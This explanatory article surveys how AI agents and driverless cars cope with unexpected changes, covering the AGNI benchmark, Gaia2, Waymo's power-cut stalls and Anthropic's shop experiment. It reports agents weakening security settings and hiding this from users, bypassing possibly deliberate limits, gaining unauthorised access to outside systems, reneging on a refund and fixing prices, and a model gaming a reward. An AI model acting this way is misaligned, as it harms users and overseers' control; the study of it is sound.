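Open-world learning is the branch of AI research that studies agents whose surroundings change after they are built. Langley defined the problem precisely in 2019. An agent has expertise that works well in a range of environments. Then something changes suddenly and without warning, and the agent's performance drops. From limited experience of the new conditions, it has to work out when the change happened and what revised expertise would restore its performance. The limit on experience rules out some successful methods. An underwater vehicle in a strong current has only one run in which to adapt, while reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, may need millions.

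DARPA announced SAIL-ON in the same year. Ted Senator, who managed the programme, asked people to imagine the rules of chess changing mid-game, Military Embedded Systems reported. He wanted an AI system to notice a change, adapt to it and update its model of the world, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA introduces SAIL-ON program*. The research teams sorted possible changes into a hierarchy. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists its levels as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events, each with easy, medium and hard versions. The programme has since ended.

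Monopoly was one of the test environments. The agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) faced hidden changes to the game, so it kept track of what it expected rents and dice to do and revised those expectations as it played. It estimated the dice with a standard statistical method that combines a starting belief with the rolls observed so far. In a simplified version, the agent starts with a belief in a fair die that is worth 60 imaginary rolls, ten for each face. Somebody then swaps in a loaded die, and 20 of the next 60 rolls are sixes. The agent's estimate of the chance of a six is now

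(10 + 20) / (60 + 60) = 25%,

halfway between the fair value of 16.7% and the observed 33.3%. With a weaker starting belief, it would adapt faster but would also mistake more lucky streaks for loaded dice.

The agent's designers didn't know which changes would come, but they had guessed that dice and rents might change and had written code to watch both. By Chollet's distinction, the agent's success with a loaded die is therefore partly evidence of its designers' foresight.

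### Measuring the drop and the recovery

Langley proposed plotting an agent's performance over time and marking when the experimenter changes something. The curve should fall at each mark and climb again as the agent adapts. He recommended averaging over tens of runs and introducing changes at random moments so the agent can't learn when to expect them.

Later work measured parts of this curve. *NovelGym* defines the "novelty impact" as the success rate just before the change minus the rate just after it. It also measures how long the agent takes to adapt, how well it performs after adapting, and whether it then works faster or slower than before. *NovPhy* reports the area under the curve of successes, which is larger when the agent recovers quickly and reaches a good final level.

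The area can be the same for very different agents. Say that two agents succeed on 90% of tasks until the environment changes, and then face 100 more. The first drops to 30%, climbs steadily to 80% over 40 tasks and stays there, so its average is

(40 × 55% + 60 × 80%) / 100 = 70%.

Suppose two agents each score 90% before a change and average 70% after it. The first falls below 70% and later recovers to above it, while the second drops to 70% and never improves. The first is better for a long job under the new conditions. The second is much better for a van that has just left the road, because only the first few decisions may matter. An "antifragile" agent, the kind Kejriwal and colleagues want, would eventually rise above its original 90%.

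SAIL-ON's evaluators measured detection separately, by the share of trials in which an agent correctly detected the change and by the number of changed tasks it needed to do so, which is at best one. False alarms have to count against the agent, since otherwise it could get a perfect score by announcing a change at every step. An agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each task has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of getting through 100 ordinary tasks without one.

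Most of these measures treat an unfinished task as a failure, but *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a test scenario in which an agent can get partial credit for stopping. The agent scores 1 if it understands the change and completes the mission, 0.5 if it detects the change and understands it well enough to justify calling the mission off, and 0 if it fails. Under a similar rule, a driver who saw the closed bridge and went home would get some credit.

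### Breaking the assumption behind a success

SAIL-ON's agents mostly had separate components for detecting and diagnosing changes. Today's agents usually run on general language models, and nobody writes down what such an agent assumes about its surroundings. In September 2026, Singh and colleagues published a method called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) that finds these assumptions by examining successful runs. It works as follows:

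1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary computer task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. A second copy of the model lists what the attempts relied on that the instructions didn't guarantee, such as a writable folder or the usual behaviour of a command.
3. Another copy changes the environment so that one of these assumptions fails, and writes a new solution that allows for the change.
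4. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the new solution works, the old one fails, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight fresh attempts without hearing about the change.
5. A last check confirms that every successful attempt dealt with the change, and that no attempt tried to cheat.

The instructions and the grading stay the same when the environment changes. In one task, the agent has to count how many lines in some log files contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI stored the same logs in a different text encoding, which puts an extra byte between the letters. The usual search command then reports zero matches without an error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and concluded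 that the words weren't there.

Singh's team compared three versions of each task: the original, the changed one, and a "disclosed" one whose instructions state what has changed but not what to do about it. If P is the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt (pass@1), then

adaptation gap = P(original) − P(changed)

disclosure gain = P(disclosed) − P(changed)

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

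If a model solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed ones and 81% of the disclosed ones, its adaptation gap is 30 points and its disclosure gain is 21 points. Its recovery fraction is therefore 21/30, or 70%.

### How much the models lost

Seven models attempted tasks from three collections. On average, pass@1 fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on 140 tasks from Endless Terminals, from 63.6% to 37.6% on 118 from TB-Lite, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. The gap looks smallest on the last set partly because the models had less to lose there. As shares of the original success rates, the losses are 37%, 41% and 29%. These are the results for Endless Terminals, with the last column calculated from the others:

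| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |

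Between GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that scored higher on the original tasks handles change worse. More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at low reasoning effort and 61.9% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

Telling the models what had changed recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, with individual models ranging from 59% to 82%. So most of the additional failures were on tasks the models could do once they knew about the change. The rest of the gap came from tasks that were still harder even with that knowledge.

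Singh and colleagues also had a model label each step of the runs to find where undisclosed changes caused problems. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 then identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its approach in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3% and 47.1%. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5.

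The study emphasises that agents often see the evidence but fail to diagnose the problem. This fits Grok-4.20 well, but GPT-5.5 almost always found the cause once it had recognised a problem. In most of its failed runs, it recognised no problem at all, sometimes because it didn't look. For example, one task was to build a login service in an environment where a hidden setting stopped the finished program from starting. In one run, GPT-5.5 launched the program, read the error and fixed it. In another, it checked that the program file existed and declared the job done. For the best model in this test, further progress may depend more on checking its work than on reasoning about errors.

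### Practising with changed environments

Ordinary training made a small model better at standard tasks but not much better at handling change. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 standard tasks with a common reinforcement-learning method. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones, so the gap grew from 29 to 46 percentage points.

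The researchers then replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half. After training on these pairs, the model solved 59.8% of the original test tasks and 29.5% of the changed ones. When it also had to label each action during training as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, the figures rose to 64.3% and 37.9%.

Rewarding the model directly for these steps worked less well. One scheme gave extra reward for trying new fixes after an action labelled as diagnosis or revision. The model used those labels far more often after a failure, but its share of failed commands more than doubled, and its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. It had apparently learned to produce the rewarded behaviour without getting better at finding causes.

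The improvement from practice may be narrow. AGNI produced both the training and test changes, so the model may partly have learned the kinds of changes AGNI tends to make. On TB-Lite, a separate source of tasks, the success rate on changed versions rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### How far the results reach

Nobody tested people on the AGNI tasks, so the study can't show whether the models adapt worse than a human programmer would. People's performance also drops sharply when they are surprised, as the airline pilots' did in the simulator, so a large drop doesn't by itself mean that a model is below human level.

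AGNI's task selection affects the results in both directions. It discards any change that GPT-5.5 fails to handle eight times in a row, which excludes the hardest surprises. It also discards changes that leave the old solution working, though most changes in ordinary use are probably of this kind. Singh and colleagues then chose the final pairs to cover low, medium and high levels of added difficulty. The average gap therefore depends on that mix and isn't an estimate of how often an agent would fail at work.

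GPT-5.5 also invented the changes, rated how plausibly they could occur in practice, and judged the runs, including its own. It gave 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for plausibility. The researchers did check whether the changes were relevant to other models, which encountered the altered part of the environment in more than 90% of runs.

Each task contains only one deliberate change, whereas at work several things may go wrong at once and hide one another's symptoms. An agent also has at most 32 turns to deal with the change. The seven models tested don't include any from Anthropic or Google, or GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 results suggest it might do considerably better.

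### When the world doesn't wait

AGNI makes its changes before the agent starts work, whereas in Meta's Gaia2 test (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), events occur while the agent is working. The test simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service, and its clock keeps running while the model is processing. In one scenario, the user is due to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and asks the agent to update the calendar if she replies with a different time or place.

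GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, succeeded in 69.2% of scenarios that needed a long series of actions, but in only 40.4% of those that tested adaptability. It scored zero on time-sensitive tasks because the long thinking that helped it elsewhere made it miss every deadline. When the researchers stopped the clock while the models generated their answers, GPT-5's score on those tasks rose to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the conflict between thinking longer and reacting in time will affect any model that reasons at length.

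According to Froger and colleagues, an average human annotator can solve every task, though more slowly than all the models. That is hard to reconcile with the time-sensitive tasks, because people who are slower than GPT-5 should miss deadlines as well, unless the simulated phone slowed them down. The researchers say its interface was partly to blame.

Gaia2 also tests how agents respond to changes that aren't complete surprises. In the property scenario, the user has already told the agent that Kaida might suggest a new time and what to do if she does. The agent has to watch for her reply and act on it, but it doesn't have to discover that an assumption has failed.

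### Ignoring good luck

An unexpected change can also help. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions to tasks in places where agents could find them. In a set of terminal tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. Agents found the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened, ran or otherwise used it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, the help text included a command that returns the solution. GPT-OSS-120B saw that text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

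Scruples about cheating probably don't explain most of the results, though perhaps some agents left the file alone as a person might rightly leave alone an answer key found on the desk before an exam. On software tasks, agents used the solution less often when they also had a file-editing tool, which shouldn't affect their honesty. Engländer and colleagues think the extra tool led agents to follow a learned routine instead of looking around. In the terminal tasks, GPT-OSS-120B also used the solution more than three times as often at high reasoning effort as at low effort.

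Telling the models to explore before starting raised scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks by an average of 2.6 points, so exploring is useful even when nobody has planted an answer. However, none of the three models in the study was a leading one, and a stronger model might make better use of what it finds.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, argues that this is a general weakness and that language-model agents explore by varying what they try, without building a model of their surroundings and improving it as they learn. This may not be true of the newest systems, given how Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games.

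### Trying too hard

More exploration isn't always better. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple computer and web tasks and simulated harmless errors, such as a missing file or an unavailable web page. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent responded with at least one action that counted as medium or high risk under the researchers' scheme. These actions included searching through unrelated private files, contacting strangers and weakening security settings. In half of these cases, the agent didn't report the unsafe behaviour to the user. Giving GPT-5 more time to think didn't make such behaviour less common.

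The 64.9% figure applies only to runs where something went wrong, and many of the agents had full access to the computer. A language model assigned the ratings, following guidelines that human experts had reviewed. Some of the categories are debatable. For example, an assistant who can't open a researcher's web page might reasonably offer to write and ask for the document. Again, there is no human comparison. But even if the ratings were far too strict, agents would still have taken unsafe actions in a large share of runs, with no attacker involved.

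In the AGNI tests, the models that adapted best kept going for longer after a change, and Engländer and colleagues found that agents did better when told to explore. However, Jha and colleagues found that exploring after an error was associated with unsafe behaviour. Persistence is useful when the agent should be trying to remove the obstacle, but a success score can't distinguish those cases from cases where it shouldn't.

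### A fault to repair or a limit to respect

An obstacle may be a fault, which nobody intended and the owner would want fixed, or a limit, which somebody put there on purpose. A fallen branch across a lane is a fault, and a locked gate is usually a limit. A driver can normally tell them apart at a glance, but on a computer a fault and a limit may produce the same "permission denied" message.

One AGNI task asks an agent to repair a program that installs software packages. AGNI added a setting that stops the program from searching the public catalogue of packages. The successful agent found and deleted the setting, which was reasonable because the user had asked for a working installer and nothing suggested that the setting was deliberate. But a company might use the same setting to limit its staff to approved software. In another AGNI task, a replacement script blocks the usual way of starting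 a server, and the successful agent starts it by another route, which would be evasion if the script were an administrator's policy.

Being right most of the time may not be good enough. Imagine that 95% of locked folders are locked by accident, that unlocking one of these saves ten minutes, and that unlocking one that somebody locked deliberately causes eight hours of trouble. An agent that always unlocks the folder gains on average

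0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 480 = −14.5 minutes.

An agent that never asks is right 19 times out of 20 but still does more harm than good. If it spent two minutes asking the owner each time, it would gain an average of 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 minutes. Yet the agent that never asks would get full marks on a test that checks only whether the file ends up in the folder.

A better test would pair each task in which an obstacle is a fault with one in which the same obstacle is a limit the agent should respect, with enough clues for a careful person to tell them apart. An agent that always forced its way through, or always gave up, would get only half of the tasks right. Singh and colleagues suggest environments that test whether agents respect access boundaries around planted traps, which would be a step in this direction. Human results would be particularly useful here, because people also break rules that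 get in the way of their work, for example by propping open fire doors or sharing passwords.

### Skill that carries over without the goal

An agent may also override a limit knowingly, because it learned a slightly different goal in training from the one its designers intended. Researchers call it "goal misgeneralisation" when an agent's abilities carry over to a new setting but the intended goal doesn't. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a program learned to play a platform game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward during training.

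*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to any kind of machine learning. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. A program that kept falling into pits would not count, because it would be incompetent. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the problem can arise only if the training environments are too uniform, or if some substitute goal matches the intended one during training but not later.

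Training on changed environments could create those conditions. AGNI guarantees that an agent can overcome every obstacle, and the basic training reward depends only on finishing the task. An agent could therefore learn to get past whatever is in the way instead of learning to do the job within the limits the owner has set. Both goals would earn the same reward on nearly every task. The agent would score just as well in the test and would behave differently only when it met a real limit. The study provides no evidence that this happened. Singh and colleagues state that their results don't establish that the agents are safe.

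If a changed environment led a system to pursue a wrong goal, greater ability could make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system that better predicts the effects of its actions will make fewer incompetent mistakes, but will also pursue a wrong goal more effectively. For example, an adaptable agent with the wrong goal would find another way into a locked folder where a clumsy one would give up.

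The unsafe behaviour that Jha and colleagues recorded could have occurred because the agent mistook deliberate limits for faults or because it had learned the wrong goal. A variation on AGNI's disclosed tasks could help distinguish these causes by telling the agent that somebody put the obstacle there deliberately and doesn't want it removed. If the agent then stops or asks, it probably lacked information or judgement before. If it understands the message but carries on, the wrong goal is the more likely cause.

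## How have AI systems reacted to surprises in real use?

There were no human results to compare with the AI results on Singh and colleagues' altered computer tasks. Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers because both meet floods, power cuts and closed lanes. The best-documented driverless fleet belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. Its cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas by November 2026.

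### When the traffic lights went dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights failed across much of the city. Drivers in California must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then crosses in turn. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark signals and programmed its driverless cars to follow the same rule. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars went through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

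At some dark signals, however, a car also sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it should go. The worker gives advice but doesn't take over the driving, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city supervisors that the cars had handled the early part of the power cut without much trouble, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening, requests were arriving faster than people could answer them. Cars waited with hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of junctions.

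*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. In 63 cases, a car stopped in a junction. Mass Transit (2026) reconstructs the evening from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m. Waymo told reporters its cars were still serving the city. At 5.46 p.m. the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that one of them was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., and at 8.24 p.m. the chief executive confirmed that all the places the mayor had listed were clear.

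Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco told the state regulator about three events in which driverless cars had directly affected the fire department's response.

Waymo's cars detected the dark traffic signals and had a suitable rule for them. The response failed because it also relied on a person answering the cars' confirmation checks quickly. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The designers had not foreseen thousands of traffic lights going dark on one evening.

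Waymo blames the backlog, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the problem to a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from their base. Both may have contributed, since a poor connection would make each request take longer.

Nobody seems to have counted how many human drivers blocked junctions that evening. The roads were already jammed, police were directing traffic by hand, and the city had advised people to stay at home. But human drivers don't normally stop in a junction to wait for advice from a call centre, so in that respect the cars probably did worse than most people would have.

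### How a safety check became a traffic jam

Waymo told the supervisors that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), or about 36 cars per worker. That may be plenty on a normal day, when few cars need help at once.

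Suppose that each request takes a worker one minute, so that the team can answer 70 a minute, and that 100 a minute start to arrive. The backlog grows by 30 a minute. After an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait

1,800 / 70 ≈ 26 minutes.

The real queue was surely less regular, but a moderate excess of requests is enough to cause very long waits. Stopped cars also block other cars, which may then need help too.

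After the power cut, Waymo sent every car an update with more information about regional outages, so that the cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters. This should help in the next power cut, but it is less clear how much it would help in an earthquake, which could damage roads and the phone network as well as the lights. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters (reprinted in Cyprus Mail) that regulators should require some proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

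### The Cruise collision of 2023

A robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, made roughly the opposite mistake. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact but dangerous when somebody is under the car. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually gave up its robotaxi service.

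Cruise's car detected the collision but misinterpreted it, so it made the wrong manoeuvre. A rule to stay stopped when uncertain would have prevented some of the woman's injuries, but it would have made the traffic jams in San Francisco two years later worse.

### Fewer crashes than people

Waymo's crash record is much better than these episodes might suggest. In the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). It also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

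An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about crashes overall. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that is funded by insurers and published the study itself. Driverless-car companies have to report minor scrapes that people seldom tell the police about, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

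| Data | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Estimates of the human crash rate depend a good deal on the method. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes alone is nearly as high as the institute's rate for all police-reported crashes, partly because Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's benchmark, its cars would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

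Results also vary by city. In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was only 35% below the human rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag puts the Austin sample at about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have about two crashes in that distance at their overall rate, so one crash more or less would change the Austin result greatly.

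These comparisons leave out freeways, and they cover only Waymo because the other companies don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. That covers every company that files reports, but it can't show how often each company's vehicles crash.

### Safer on average, worse in a surprise

A crash rate averages over millions of miles, and nothing unexpected happens on most of them. People crash on ordinary roads because they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A computer has none of these problems, and it isn't startled as the pilots in the simulator were. It can therefore have a much lower crash rate than people without handling surprises well.

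Suppose that 1% of miles involve something unexpected. People have 4 crashes per million ordinary miles and 10 per million unexpected ones, while a driverless car has 0.9 and 39. The overall rates are

people: 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 10 = 4.06

driverless car: 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 39 ≈ 1.28.

These invented figures give exactly the totals the institute found, even though in them the driverless car is almost four times as dangerous as people when something unexpected happens. The totals would be the same if the car had about 1.25 crashes per million ordinary miles and 4 per million unexpected ones, which would make it safer than people in both conditions. Researchers would need to know which miles were unexpected to tell which case is closer to the truth, and the mileage data don't include that.

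Crash statistics leave out some bad reactions. A car that holds up a fire engine hasn't crashed, so the 1,600 stops in San Francisco did not by themselves change Waymo's crash rate. In March 2026, a Waymo stopped across a street in Austin and forced an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The delay could have led to a death that would not appear in the crash statistics.

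### One surprise, a thousand cars

Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another, which limits the damage on any one day. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 is stuck 1% of the time and the cars get stuck independently, about ten are stuck at any moment, and rarely more than 20. If they all get stuck for the same reason, there may be no trouble for 99 hours and then 1,000 stranded cars in the hundredth. The average is ten in both cases, but a city can tow away ten cars much more easily than 1,000 at once.

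The power cut came closest to this, but there were smaller examples in 2026. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) described how idling Waymos ran out of charge in the gridlock after the city's Fourth of July fireworks and blocked traffic further. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into the same closed work zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. Later that month, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets in a storm, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

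People can make shared mistakes too. Thousands of drivers may follow the same faulty map, and everyone on a foggy motorway has the same poor view. But some of them will slow down, turn off or ignore the map.

Shared software has an advantage too, because the company can correct the whole fleet with one update, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. But it is hard to make the correction broad enough. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after cars had driven into closed work zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the software, and then resumed freeway rides. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV pointed out that the latest incidents had happened after the corrections. In one of them, which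 didn't involve a work zone, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

Another recall followed on 20 November. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that it also covered junctions where a person directs the traffic. Most drivers know without being told that a police officer's raised hand overrides a green light. Lenat would have called this kind of knowledge common sense, and a car can get it wrong and still have an excellent crash record.

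In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymos tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per mile has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The run of incidents therefore doesn't prove that the cars are getting worse. The DMV acted on particular incidents rather than on a comparison with human drivers. That seems reasonable for a regulator that has to protect road workers, but people also drive into work zones, and it leaves open whether Waymo's cars do so more often.

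### Who does the rescuing

The crash figures reflect the combined performance of the cars and the remote workers who help them. Waymo's safety chief told Congress in February 2026 that some of these workers are in the Philippines, according to The Daily Dot's *"Fully autonomous" until it isn't*. He said they mostly don't drive the cars themselves.

Other people help the cars without having agreed to. During the power cut, police officers had to get Waymos moved from at least four junctions, and the head of the city's emergency department complained that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance". According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo accepts that its cars rely too much on emergency workers to move them.

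Asking for help isn't a weakness in itself, but the helper's time should be counted, and help is hardest to get when an event affects everybody. A fair comparison would record how often each driver needed help, how long it took to arrive and what happened when it didn't.

### An AI shopkeeper

AI agents have also tried running a business, where most surprises come from customers. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work, such as filling the shelves.

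Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius, an AI running a shop, found suppliers for unusual requests and refused some improper ones, but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After someone asked for a tungsten cube, it began selling metal cubes below cost. Staff talked it into discounts, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

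Claudius's strangest lapse began on 31 March, when it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next day, it announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model couldn't do that, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It eventually went back to work after wrongly concluding that someone had altered it for an April Fool's joke. Nobody fully understood what had caused the episode.

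In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Claudius now had better tools, including records of what each item had cost, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also gave it an AI manager, which was of limited help because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it quoted a price helped more, but people, not Claudius, devised that procedure after the first phase.

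Claudius still made mistakes in new situations. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery until someone mentioned that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Few human shopkeepers would know that either. When staff reported shoplifting, Claudius offered one of them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A local shopkeeper probably would have known the pay was too low. Besides carrying the boxes, people still had to get Claudius out of awkward situations with customers.

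The office shop was a hard test because many of the customers worked in AI and enjoyed trying to fool Claudius. It was also forgiving, since mistakes did little harm and the people in charge could step in at any time. The experiment didn't include a shop with a human manager and the same customers, so it can't show how far Claudius fell short of a person.

By February 2026, such agents had improved more at running a business than at behaving ethically. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending business for a year, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It earned more than earlier models, but it also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it agreed prices with its competitors. It knew what the customer expected, so withholding the refund didn't show a lack of common-sense knowledge.

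In 2026, several laboratories reported that agents had responded to obstacles with resourceful but unauthorised actions. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI published a technical report in August on a similar incident with its own agents. These agents were good at getting past obstacles but went beyond the limits of their task. They should have stopped and asked, which Waymo's cars did too often during the power cut.

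## Can a test of the unexpected stay unexpected?

The San Francisco power cut was a real surprise, but nobody can rerun it with human drivers in the same places. Researchers can design a test that people and AI systems both take, but developers can prepare for it once they know about it. Landman and colleagues had a similar problem with pilots, because they could probably convince each pilot only once that the stall exercises were over.

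A model may have seen the test's questions, or close copies of them, in its training data, which researchers call contamination. It may also have practised on many similar questions without seeing any of the real ones. Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination but does little to stop this kind of practice.

### Has the model seen the questions?

Test questions can contaminate a model's training data without anyone cheating. People discuss the questions on forums and copy them into papers, and developers collect that text along with the rest of the web. A developer can search its training data for long runs of words from a test, though this misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, so some test designers add a unique random string to their files. A model that can complete the string was probably trained on a copy of the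 files.

Outsiders can also compare a model's scores on puzzles posted before and after its training data ended. If it does much better on the older puzzles, it may be remembering answers. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) built *Puzzling-Bench* from 23,777 riddles, ciphers and other puzzles that people had posted on the website Puzzling Stack Exchange since 2014. For six of the nine models tested, 254 of these puzzles appeared after the training data ended.

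This check only detects large effects. The best model, GPT-6.1, solved about 75% of a shared set of puzzles. At that success rate, the standard error of a score on 254 puzzles is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 254) ≈ 2.7 points.

Comparing two sets of that size raises the standard error to about 3.8 points, so memory would have to raise the score on the older puzzles by 7 or 8 points before the difference could be distinguished from chance. Even then, the newer puzzles might simply be harder. The supply of fresh puzzles also shrinks whenever a developer releases a model with more recent training data.

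### Knowing the format

ARC Prize found signs that a model had already learned the format of its test. Models receive the grid puzzles as rows of digits. ARC's own displays show those digits as colours, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. ARC Prize's prompts didn't mention ARC or the colours, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that developers can overfit to even a private test, deliberately or not, if its questions are too similar to the public ones. ARC Prize couldn't measure how much this had helped.

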